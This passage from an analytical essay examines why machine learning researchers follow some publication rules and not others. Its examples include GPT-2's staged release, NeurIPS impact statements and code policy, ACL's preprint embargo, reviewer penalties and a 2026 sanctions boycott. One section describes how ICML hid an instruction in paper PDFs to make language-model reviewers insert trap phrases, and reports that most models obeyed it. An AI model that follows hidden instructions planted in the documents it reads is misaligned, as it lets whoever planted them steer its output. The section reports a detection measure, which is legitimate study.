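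Researchers were also divided over whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. It notes that they answered before reasoning models arrived. They also answered almost two years before Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, so the survey can't show whether that decision changed anyone's mind.

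| Fieldwork | Respondents | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Institutions should review the ethics of publishing | 59% |
| April–June 2022 | 48 people in NLP | Dual use is important to their own research | 77% |
| May–June 2022 | 327 authors in NLP | Releasing easily misused systems is unethical | 59% |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | Creators are responsible for their systems' effects | About 67% |

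These figures don't show a trend, because the teams asked different questions of different groups. The two results of 59% match by coincidence. Nobody seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' question about pre-publication review. They did compare one answer with a similar survey from 2016, and found that the share who wanted more priority for AI safety had risen from 49% to 68% by 2019. But the definition of AI safety had changed between the surveys, which could account for some of the rise.

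Specialists' arguments about open models have become more precise. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that one should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. People who accept this standard can still disagree about how much added risk is too much. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still complained that "openness is often treated as a goal in itself", and proposed that developers release a model's weights only after showing that this is safe.

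Experts may not agree even about extreme cases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions a poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. One poll cited in passing is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that experts have converged.

Recent practice in one specialty suggests that many researchers still see openness as the default. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) found that 39% of papers on large models for satellite imagery came without weights. It calls this a "troubling trend" because other teams cannot compare or reuse the models, and recommends that researchers publish the weights of reusable models or name the constraint that prevents it.

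### Why support exceeds compliance

Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. The survey questions were about reviews by institutions and the release of dangerous systems, while the conference figures are counts of paragraphs in papers, most of which describe nothing very dangerous. A theorist can think it wrong to release an easily misused system and still write "N/A" under broader impacts without contradiction. The 59% in the NLP survey is better compared with what teams did with models like GPT-2, and by that measure support and compliance were not far apart. Six of the eight teams that faced the decision during OpenAI's staged release withheld something, though some had other motives.

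Self-selection could also have inflated support. Suppose that only 33% of NLP researchers thought such releases unethical, the same as the share of NeurIPS papers that discussed societal impact in 2021. The survey would then have found 59% only if people who held this view were about 2.9 times as likely to respond as people who didn't. That is possible with a 5% response rate, but it would be surprising in a survey that also covered topics such as linguistic structure and research funding. It is more plausible in Kaffee and colleagues' survey, which was openly about misuse. But self-selection cannot explain why so many of their respondents expressed concern and took no precautions, since the same people gave both answers.

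The NLP survey is evidence against mistaken beliefs about colleagues' opinions as a general explanation, at least for releases in that field. Nobody asked researchers about their colleagues' behaviour or willingness to object, so they could still have been wrong about those. They may have known that many colleagues shared their concerns. They may also have known that few would do anything about a careless statement, as most NeurIPS authors surveyed in 2020 seem to have. In that case, telling them the results of an opinion survey would not change much.

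The other possible explanations are that researchers agree only in the abstract, and that they sincerely agree but find compliance too burdensome. Surveys across the sciences show a similar pattern. Digital Science's *The State of Open Data 2025*, which draws on ten years of answers from more than 43,000 researchers, reports that belief in open data remains strong while support for requiring it is falling. People can value a practice and still resist a rule requiring it, perhaps because they never thought the value applied to their own case, or because they did but found the rule too demanding.

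The existing data cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because none of the survey questions described a particular model or what researchers would give up by being cautious. Few papers used ISMIR's optional ethics page, which suggests only that page limits are not the main obstacle.

A survey experiment could do better by describing a specific model to each respondent and randomly varying the length of the delay, the risk of losing priority and the share of rivals expected to wait. If support dropped when respondents were asked about a realistic model, even with no delay, that would suggest they agreed only in the abstract. If support held at first and then fell as the delay grew, the burden of waiting would be the better explanation. If support rose with the share of rivals expected to wait, respondents would be showing the conditional preference that Bicchieri describes.

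## Comparison cases: publication rules the field has enforced

Machine learning researchers may have responded weakly to rules about harm because they cannot hold each other to any rule, or because these rules were hard to enforce. Rules on journal access, code, anonymity and reviewing help separate the two explanations, because they apply to many of the same people. In one case thousands of researchers joined a boycott within weeks, and in others conferences rejected hundreds of papers.

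### The pledge against a subscription journal

In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a public statement against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal due to start in January 2019. Signatories promised not to submit to it, review for it or edit it. In the statement, which the university hosted, they saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the field, so they would also have objected to a journal that charged authors instead of readers.

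Dietterich told Retraction Watch that he had expected strong support but was surprised by how quickly it came (*Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning*, 2018). He released the statement on a Saturday evening, and by Tuesday morning it had 2,160 signatures. By 15 May it had about 3,000, mostly from academic computer scientists, according to a Science report excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). Researchers in industry also signed (The Register, *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal*, 2018).

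The pledge built on an existing norm, since NeurIPS, ICML and most other leading outlets charged neither readers nor authors for papers. In 2001 the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* had resigned together to found a free competitor, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Signers in 2018 could therefore expect colleagues to agree, and the public list of names soon showed that they did.

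Signing required little sacrifice from most researchers, because the new journal had no reputation yet and careers in the field depended on conferences. Signing probably meant giving up more for people who worked between machine learning and biology or medicine, where a Nature title counts for more. The journal was trying to attract these researchers when it replied that it could "co-exist" with free outlets by connecting different fields. The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018) reproduced the reply. If a signatory broke the pledge, others could only point it out.

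The boycott did not stop the journal, which by 2021 was well enough established to set its own rules on ethical statements. Nobody seems to have compared the list of signatories with the journal's authors and referees, so it is unclear how many kept their word. A journal needs only a tiny fraction of a field's papers, so this one would have survived even if every signatory had stayed away. The signatures are good evidence that researchers endorsed free access and could organise quickly, but weaker evidence that the pledge changed what anyone did.

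### Asking for code

In early 2019 the NeurIPS board approved a policy on code that the programme chairs had drafted. NeurIPS expected code with accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm, but did not require it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that fewer than half of papers came with code in 2018. In 2019, 40% had code at submission and 74.4% by the final version.

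Compliance was probably higher still among the papers the policy covered. Theory was the main subject of 9% of submissions. If the same share of accepted papers were mainly about theory, and none of those included code, then about 82% of the other accepted papers did.

To share their code, authors had to spend time tidying it up, and companies risked giving away intellectual property. Some researchers objected that they used confidential medical or financial data, or that their experiments were too expensive for anyone to repeat. Authors from industry often left the code out at submission and supplied it after acceptance. NeurIPS did not penalise those who never supplied it, although papers with code tended to get higher scores. Reviewers may have rewarded openness, or well-organised teams may write better papers and also have code ready to share.

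It is hard to tell how much of the increase was due to the policy, because sharing was already spreading and NeurIPS had no comparison group. The same year, ICML got code with 67% of its papers by encouraging authors to share it and telling them that it would count in decisions. If most authors supplied code under so little pressure, many must have thought the request was reasonable. Two years later, when NeurIPS let authors leave out any discussion of harm, only about a third of papers included one.

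Sharing code also benefits the author, since other researchers are more likely to use and cite a method they can run. In 3,881 reviews of papers without code, reviewers said they wished they had it. But when code was available, they looked at it in fewer than half of reviews (2,255 of 5,298).

NeurIPS introduced a compulsory reproducibility checklist alongside the policy, with less impressive results. Authors had to complete it at submission and again for the final version. In 87% of submissions they said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, but in 36% they marked error bars, which show the uncertainty of a result, as not applicable. Only 34% of reviewers who were asked found the answers useful. Where authors said they had supplied code, reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of submissions. Pineau and colleagues, who had helped to run the programme, wrote that they did not yet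 have conclusive evidence that it improved papers.

### Delaying preprints to protect anonymity

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) went further in 2018 by requiring authors to delay making work public. Under its *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, authors could not post or update a preprint under their own names from one month before the submission deadline until they had a decision. Authors who broke this rule could expect rejection. ACL wanted to keep reviewers from favouring famous people and institutions.

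The wait could last several months, during which a rival might post similar work. Critics argued that this was hardest on junior researchers, who most needed the attention. Still, many authors seem to have waited. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) checked nearly 47,000 papers from ACL venues for preprints posted before the submission deadline. The share with one was 19.9% in 2023, the last full year of the rule, and rose to 39.3% in 2024 and 47.8% in 2025.

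These figures don't measure violations, because the rule allowed authors to post more than a month before the deadline, and many of the 19.9% probably did so. The count also misses anyone who posted after the deadline. If authors in 2023 had been as keen to post early as those in 2025, the rule would have held back about 28 papers in every 100. The true effect was probably smaller because preprints were becoming more popular anyway, but a sudden doubling in the year of the repeal is hard to explain without the repeal.

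Some authors complied with the rule without serving its purpose. In LMU Munich's *Comment 267*, a researcher complained that people were racing to finish papers a month early so they could post them in time. A graduate student told Pranav and colleagues that this was easier at a well-resourced institution, which would have given an advantage to the authors whose names the rule was meant to hide.

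ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* proposed dropping the anonymity period, and ACL says it adopted a working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024. The change applied from the 15 February deadline. Papers under review still had to be anonymous, but authors could post and discuss versions with their names on them elsewhere.

The delay ended with the rule, so most of the authors who had waited were probably responding to the threat of rejection. They also had little reason to keep waiting after ACL said it no longer expected them to. But researchers could oppose the rule and still support its aim. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, most of those who took a side had said that anonymous review justified some restrictions.

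The rule also addressed a real problem. Pranav and colleagues analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers and found that papers from the 50 most prolific institutions scored 0.26 points higher, on a five-point scale, when the reviewer knew who had written them. They found no significant difference for other institutions. The people they interviewed were mostly indifferent to the repeal or in favour of it, and several thought the rule had done little to protect anyone. The study had only 14 interviews and 75 survey responses, so it is a rough guide to opinion.

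The six years before the repeal matter more to the question of cohesion than the repeal itself. In that time ACL got authors to postpone publicity, which people often call impossible in machine learning. It did this with a date anyone could check on arXiv and a penalty authors feared. ACL then consulted its members, and its executive committee voted to end the rule.

### Penalties for bad reviewing

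Conferences have become stricter about reviewing than about almost anything else. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had written "highly irresponsible" reviews, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. NeurIPS reversed decisions in 11 such cases later that year.

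*Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes two levels of penalty. Late reviewers and their co-authors could not see the reviews of their shared papers until the late reviewers had finished, and at worst they lost the first five days of the period for replying to criticism. For gross negligence, such as submitting a placeholder instead of a review, an area chair flagged the review and the reviewer had a chance to fix it. If the programme chairs confirmed that serious problems remained, they could reject the reviewer's own papers.

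A co-author who has done nothing wrong may reasonably find this unfair, but it probably makes the rule more effective, because everyone on the paper has a reason to remind a careless colleague. Authors also notice when they get a bad review. Most reviewers are authors themselves, so they have an interest in punishing negligent reviewing even though the rule constrains them.

ICML imposed a far larger penalty in 2026. It let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models entirely and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to work under the first. ICML then hid an instruction in every paper's PDF telling language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

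Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each review. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers responsible for them had broken the ban.

A penalty this heavy can deter cheating even if cheaters are seldom caught. Suppose a language model saves a reviewer five hours, and losing a paper wastes 200 hours of work (both figures are invented). Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 2.5%. In ICML's tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so a reviewer who uploaded the paper and copied the answer could expect to lose far more time than they saved. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, but these reviewers presumably had not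 heard of it or did not expect ICML to act.

### Rejecting position papers written by AI

NeurIPS also has a track for position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. For 2026 its chairs required people to write these papers substantially by themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. They reasoned that a reader cannot tell whether the authors have checked a machine-written argument, so reviewers end up checking it.

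The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into passages and estimates what percentage are AI-generated. According to NeurIPS (2026), the chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions (18.4%) without review and normally without appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had another problem, such as an author with another rejected submission. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. For a further 123 papers, the chairs asked the authors to prove with version histories that they had developed the ideas themselves.

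NeurIPS had rejected only four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, out of nearly ten times as many submissions. The chairs in 2026 could penalise so many because a detector, Pangram, scored every paper. It is unclear how reliable the scores were. Earlier audits had put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean at most about one false positive among the 969 papers. The chairs' own tests found no false positives for permitted uses, but they used only ten passages.

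Heavy enforcement did not mean that authors accepted the rule. With its standard settings, Pangram gave its maximum score to 8.2% of position papers in 2025 and to 28.2% in 2026, the year of the ban. The chairs admitted that the community was "in substantial disagreement" about AI and said they were trying to build a norm. For 2026, ICLR rejected papers for extensive AI use only if the authors had not disclosed it. Both conferences punished some uses of AI, but their rules do not show that the field agrees on which uses to punish.

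### The boycott over US sanctions

In March 2026 NeurIPS faced pressure over one of its own rules. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had said in a new handbook, published on 23 March, that its foundation could not provide services such as peer review and publication to people representing sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool covering many more organisations than NeurIPS had excluded before. Reuters named the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

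Opposition formed within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked researchers in China not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, as 张 reports. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend. It also said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements in applications to its programmes.

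NeurIPS withdrew the clause later that day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) called the link an error caused by miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and denied that it had meant to exclude more people than the law required. The corrected policy covered only the Specially Designated Nationals list, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers, according to the Reuters reporter Baptista.

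The timing suggests that the boycott mattered, but NeurIPS might have corrected a genuine mistake anyway once somebody pointed it out. It had reason to act quickly because, according to The Wire China, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference in 2025. NeurIPS could also drop the broader exclusion without breaking US law. A boycott of a legally required rule would have been a harder test, and NeurIPS still applies the narrower list.

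The Chinese associations could organise a boycott so quickly because they control things researchers need, including travel money and official recognition of papers. A former NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many Chinese colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Giving up a major publication to avoid a penalty resembles following a binding norm, but the pressure came partly from official bodies rather than from colleagues, and it applied only to researchers in China.

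Individual researchers elsewhere objected without any such pressure. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review for NeurIPS that year, although she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country. She welcomed the correction the next day, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports.

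CAST did not lift its penalties after the apology. A boycott that continues after the other side has given way no longer gives that side a reason to comply, so CAST probably had other aims as well. The Wire China reports that CAST and other national bodies approached organisers of Chinese conferences about making those conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always tie their destiny to rules made by others.

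It is unclear how many people stayed away. Submissions to NeurIPS rose by 42% in 2026. The conference also received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before (NeurIPS, 2026). Neither figure separates out China, so growth elsewhere could have hidden a fall there.

In 2018 Dietterich organised thousands of people by putting up a web page and appealing to a shared belief in free access. The Chinese associations used money and career incentives, and organised along national lines. Both campaigns defended researchers' access to publication. A campaign for restraint would have to ask researchers to give up some of that access, and no body with CAST's power over its members has tried to organise one across the field.

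### Enforced and unenforced rules compared

| Rule | Enforced? | Are breaches visible? | Who pays? | Can a gatekeeper penalise? | Do members agree on the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal pledge, 2018 | No | Submissions, once published | Signatories, slightly | No | Widely |
| NeurIPS code policy, 2019 | No, but mostly followed | Yes | Authors, who also gain users | Yes, but NeurIPS chose not to | Mostly |
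| ACL anonymity period, 2018–24 | Yes | Yes, from preprint dates | Authors, especially junior ones | Yes | Mostly, but not on the method |
| Reviewing duties, 2025–26 | Yes | Yes, to organisers | Reviewers, and co-authors if they fail | Yes | Mostly |
| Ban on AI-written position papers, 2026 | Yes | Partly, with a detector | Authors | Yes | No |
| CAST's boycott, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Researchers in China | Yes | On the original complaint |
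| Broader-impact statement, 2020 | Barely | Omissions yes, carelessness hardly | Authors, an hour or two | Yes, but NeurIPS promised not to reject papers for it | Partly |
| Staged release, 2019 | No | Yes | The developer that waits | No | No |

Agreement does not seem to be necessary for enforcement, since NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers under a disputed rule. A heavy burden does not rule out enforcement either, since ACL made authors wait for months. In the clearly enforced cases, organisers could detect a breach and a gatekeeper was willing to reject papers over it. Staged release had no gatekeeper, and careless impact statements were hard to detect. These cases are a small selection, and several attracted attention because the penalties were large.

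The beneficiaries differ too. Better reviewing and shared code benefit other researchers, who write and enforce the rules. Delaying the release of a model that could help fraudsters mostly protects people who will never review a paper or vote on a conference policy.

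## Does the reception show that machine learning lacks cohesion?

A sceptic could turn this history into a short argument against the field:

1. The three initiatives were serious attempts to set a shared norm.
2. None of them became binding.
3. A cohesive field would have made at least one of them binding.
4. So the field lacks cohesion.
5. So nobody can rely on it to hold back more dangerous publications.

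Statement 4 follows if the three above it are true. Statement 5 depends on statement 4, but it also assumes that researchers would behave the same way when more was at stake, and that only a cohesive field can withhold anything.

Shevlane comes closest to defending this argument. He calls the field "anarchic", meaning that it has many research groups with very few obligations to one another, and he doubts that any of the arrangements he studied could cope with the most dangerous systems. But he gives five reasons why AI research is hard to control, and only the lack of mutual obligations concerns cohesion. Even a united field would face the other four, which are that progress comes in small steps, researchers have strong incentives to publish, they work far from the uses of their results, and cloud-computing companies profit when anyone can train an advanced model.

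### Were the attempts serious?

The people behind these initiatives clearly meant them seriously. OpenAI's staff withheld GPT-2 knowing that colleagues would object, NeurIPS applied its rule to every author, and the Partnership on AI worked on its advice for two years. But they were poorly equipped to create a norm, so their failure is weaker evidence about the field's cohesion than the failure of a stronger attempt would be.

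OpenAI acted alone, on a question few people had considered. Rebecca Crootof (2019), a law professor, calls the company a "norm entrepreneur", someone who tries to get others to adopt a new norm, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*. She observed that October that AI researchers had no agreed obligations when they published. Governments, companies and professional bodies were publishing many ethical principles for AI, but she named only three documents that discussed when to limit a release, and one of them was OpenAI's charter. No one had settled whether the research team, its institution, an independent board or a government should weigh the risks.

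The NeurIPS rule was in place for one year and came with little guidance. Prunkl and colleagues class it as "governance from within", in which a research community regulates itself. They complain that the organisers never explained precisely what the statements were for. An author who doesn't know whether the aim is to expose unethical work, inform governments or prompt reflection can hardly tell what a good statement looks like, and the reviewers NeurIPS asked to check the statements had no standard to apply. Prunkl and colleagues also warn that when a community has not yet agreed on its norms, disagreement can undermine the people who try to enforce them.

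Shevlane's more basic objection is that organisers started from what they could control and then looked for risks to fit. NeurIPS influenced how authors wrote about surveillance because it could, although a large share of AI research helps to build surveillance tools whatever the authors write. He suggests that delaying all of a laboratory's papers by a year might come closer to addressing the real danger, even though it would seem arbitrary. If he is right, some of the researchers who were indifferent to the statements had judged the rule correctly.

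The field's youth could also explain the reception. The Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that biosecurity and cybersecurity already had norms for publishing risky work, and that AI had had less time to develop them. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) describes how security conferences introduced ethics committees and gave ethics more weight in their calls for papers over about a decade. One year at NeurIPS was short by comparison.

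However, a field does not always develop a shared norm with time. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) finds that security and privacy conferences still have no community-wide ethical standard, so one may publish work that another has rejected. It recommends a steering body for the whole community. Machine learning is also several years older than it was in 2021, so its youth is a weaker excuse now.

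The people behind these attempts were therefore serious about them, but it is doubtful that the attempts were designed seriously. The Partnership's white paper fits the premise of a serious attempt least well, because it offered advice without asking anyone to commit to anything.

### Did none of them become binding?

Parts of the initiatives have survived. NeurIPS still asks authors about harm, and its guidance, reprinted in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), lists "gated release of models" among the ways to reduce it. OpenAI did something similar when it gave GPT-2 to selected partners.

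The companies kept less of the original idea. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, gradual release did not catch on. Companies settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. GPT-2 may have influenced this practice, since OpenAI had argued that a developer should look for misuse before giving everyone access. But companies also have commercial and legal reasons to test their products.

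Crootof points out that "all norms enjoy only limited compliance", so it would be unfair to call a norm binding only if every researcher follows it. The definition used here does not require universal compliance.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026), a study of ICLR papers, comes close to testing whether a norm about harm binds authors. It focuses on authors who had to submit a paper elsewhere after a reviewer had flagged it on ethical grounds. The ethical concern still applied, although the reviewer no longer had any power over the paper. The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the two versions.

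| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in wording or framing | 153 | 34% |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and saw authors make partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then leave those concessions out of the next version. Of the three authors who agreed to an interview, one compared peer review to a coin flip and another called it "really about an editorial process".

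Nishi and colleagues emphasise that 83% of authors did not change their methods or procedures. That figure probably makes the authors look worse than they were. About half of the public NeurIPS ethics reviews in 2021 asked authors only to identify or discuss a problem, and if ICLR's reviewers were similar, they often wanted only a change of wording. Some flags will also have been mistaken. The study leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it gives no figure for how often authors ignore technical criticism after a rejection. Even so, 49% made no visible change, which is hard to explain if authors felt bound by the norm once nobody could penalise them.

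Some evidence points to a slower change in what computer scientists write about. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in about 100,000 AI papers. Teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers wrote 49% of these sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024, although such teams did not become more common. Markus and colleagues suggest evolving norms as one explanation, along with a shift towards applied work and the growth of computational social science. But the overall share of such sentences fluctuated without a clear trend, and the study counted sentences about healthcare and misuse alike. Computer scientists may have become more comfortable with these subjects without feeling any obligation to hold work back.

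The premise that no initiative produced a binding norm therefore holds up fairly well. Authors must still answer a set of questions, and companies still take some precautions for their own reasons.

### Would a cohesive field have made one of them binding?

This is the weakest premise, because a field can be cohesive and still reject a particular norm. Crootof writes that early giants of machine learning consciously created its norm of openness. If researchers were united behind that norm, they would probably ridicule a laboratory that withheld a model, resent a rule that made them advertise the dangers of their work, and ignore advice about restricting access. They did much of this. On this view, researchers were defending an existing norm, and the sceptic is wrong to conclude from their reaction that the field could not maintain one.

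Researchers also had a good reason to defend openness: withholding code makes it much harder for colleagues to find out whether a result is true. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports an attempt to repeat published AI studies, which succeeded for 86% of those that had shared both code and data, but for only 33% of those that had shared data alone.

The trouble with this objection is that openness may not have been binding either. In the 2019 survey of authors, barely a fifth thought that researchers must always share a trained model, and most teams with a model like GPT-2 withheld part of it. The replication study describes experiments on language models whose code and training data are unavailable as a worrisome trend. It suggests summarily rejecting papers whose authors withhold code or data without good reason, which would be unnecessary if reviewers already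 did so. The field seems to have been fairly united about sharing papers and methods, but much less so about sharing models.

Even if the objection succeeds and the sceptic is wrong about cohesion, the sceptic would still be right not to rely on the field to limit dangerous publications. A field united around openness might resist restraint more effectively than a divided one.

Researchers also disagreed about the facts. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) separates several disagreements that had been conflated. People differed over how much harm misuse would do, how much harm secrecy would do, whether restricting a release would prevent misuse in practice, and whether more dangerous systems were coming. Two researchers could share the rule "do not release a model that will flood the internet with fake news" and still disagree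 about whether it applied to GPT-2, because they had different expectations of what the model would do.

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gives a reason to doubt that the disagreement was only factual. He cited a count of at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and argued that their apparent agreement rested on words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people interpret in conflicting ways. These conflicts appear only when somebody has to apply the principles. "Responsible publication" could easily be another such phrase. One researcher might take it to mean protecting the public from forgers, and another giving students in poorer countries the same tools as Google. More evidence about GPT-2 would not have settled which of these matters more.

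A further objection is that restraint was simply too expensive for individuals. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, make this case about the military use of AI. In their model, each institution chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, while its competitors' average is *R*. With their default numbers, which are illustrative, its payoff is

0.8(1 − *r*)*R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

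The first term is the advantage of being unrestrained while others hold back, the second is the prestige of behaving ethically, and the third is the burden of restraint. An institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*R*)/1.2, or zero if that is negative. When every institution does this, each ends up at 0.15. If they could all commit to the same level, each would do best at about 0.39.

In this model, an institution holds back less when its competitors hold back more, whereas someone with Bicchieri's conditional preference would hold back more. OpenAI's restraint in 2019 was an opportunity for an institution like those in the model, much as it was for the students who copied GPT-2.

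The model is not quite enough to defend the field's cohesion. A cohesive community should be able to close a gap like the one between 0.15 and 0.39 by penalising whoever falls short. If a community cannot do so because restraint is too burdensome, that explains the failure, but the community still lacks cohesion in the sense used here, at least on that subject.

Other fields also follow publication norms poorly, which makes the problem less peculiar to machine learning. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report that within months of ChatGPT's release, all the major academic publishers began to require authors to disclose their use of AI. Three years later, in the fields where disclosure has been measured, only 1% to 2% of papers disclosed any use, though use was widespread. Authors had a reason not to disclose it, since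 readers rated a manuscript about a third of a point lower on a five-point scale when they knew that AI had helped. Data sharing is still inconsistent, and few researchers outside experimental psychology register their hypotheses in advance. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary norms work when people can see who is not complying and when compliance brings immediate benefits.

Staged release had visible defectors and no immediate benefits, and careless impact statements were hard to detect. If medicine and economics would probably have failed the same test, the premise sets a standard that few sciences could meet. Even if this means that few sciences are cohesive, a lack of cohesion would not distinguish machine learning from most other sciences.

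Mittelstadt thinks that AI lacks four things that medicine has: a common aim with a legal duty to put the patient first, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and ways to hold people accountable. Doctors can lose their licences, whereas the two largest associations for computing professionals can only expel a member, who can still work in the field. He cites research finding that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on behaviour unless an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it.

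His comparison was about AI developers in general, and it underestimates what conferences can do to academics. A conference can't take away anyone's right to practise, but it can reject a paper that a doctoral student needs for a job. In 2026 two conferences rejected papers by hundreds of authors over the use of AI. Organisers enforced rules that many authors disliked where they could detect a breach and were willing to reject papers for it, which suggests that the field has some cohesion. Machine learning can get its members to follow rules on how they write and review papers, but it has not shown that it can do the same for what they release.

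### An example with invented probabilities

We can compare the rival explanations by asking how likely the events that followed would be if each were true. Suppose someone starts in 2019 thinking it equally likely that the field has no cohesion and that it is cohesive around openness. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Observation | If there is no cohesion | If there is cohesion around openness |
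|---|---|---|
| Well-known researchers ridicule a laboratory for withholding a model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Most teams with a similar model withhold something, but a few release everything | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Most authors stop discussing harm once they may leave it out | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| No laboratory announces that it is adopting the Partnership's advice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Multiplying down each column gives the last row, assuming the observations are independent given either explanation. The probability of cohesion around openness rises from 50% to about 52%. The ridicule favours that explanation, but the teams that withheld their models count against it, and the other two observations were likely under either explanation.

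If researchers without a shared norm would rarely mock anyone, so that the 0.5 became 0.3, the result would be 64%, which is still far from conclusive. The table also leaves out other possibilities, such as a cohesive field whose members were undecided about the danger.

A more informative test would be how researchers respond when a respected laboratory withholds a model and gives no plausible safety reason. Suppose the probability that they would impose a real penalty, such as marking down papers that depend on the model, is 0.6 if they are united around openness and 0.1 if they are not united around anything. Seeing such a penalty would then raise the 52% to about 86%, and seeing none would lower it to about 32%.

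Events since 2019 look more like the second outcome, at least for companies. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4, and researchers complained but kept basing experiments on closed models. Academics who withhold their code may face a greater penalty, since NeurIPS papers with code tended to get higher scores. The norm of openness could therefore bind universities but not the companies whose models they want to study.

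Another informative case would be a model that nearly everyone agreed was dangerous. Researchers should still resist limits on releasing it if the field is united around openness, but they should accept those limits if they had only doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous.

### Would a plainer danger change the response?

Mittelstadt notes that medicine often strengthened its rules after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. On this reading, machine learning has not yet had the disaster that would strengthen its norms, so the way researchers argued in 2019 over GPT-2, a program that wrote passable news articles, is a poor guide to how they would behave after one. This is plausible, but a norm that appears only after a disaster would come too late for the people the disaster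 harmed.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 provides a partial test. The danger was far better documented than GPT-2's was in 2019. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, when no model could complete them before April 2025. Experts still disagreed. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said that many professors in his field saw "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was a big deal but unlikely to be the end of the world, and noted that the test networks had almost no defences. Both pointed out that people in cybersecurity have little to lose by predicting calamity. The argument resembled the one over GPT-2, although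 fewer people denied that the model mattered.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's next release would show whether Anthropic had set a norm or made an exception. Within a month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model for computer security, available only to vetted defenders. This looks like a competitor copying a precaution, but it is ambiguous evidence of a norm.

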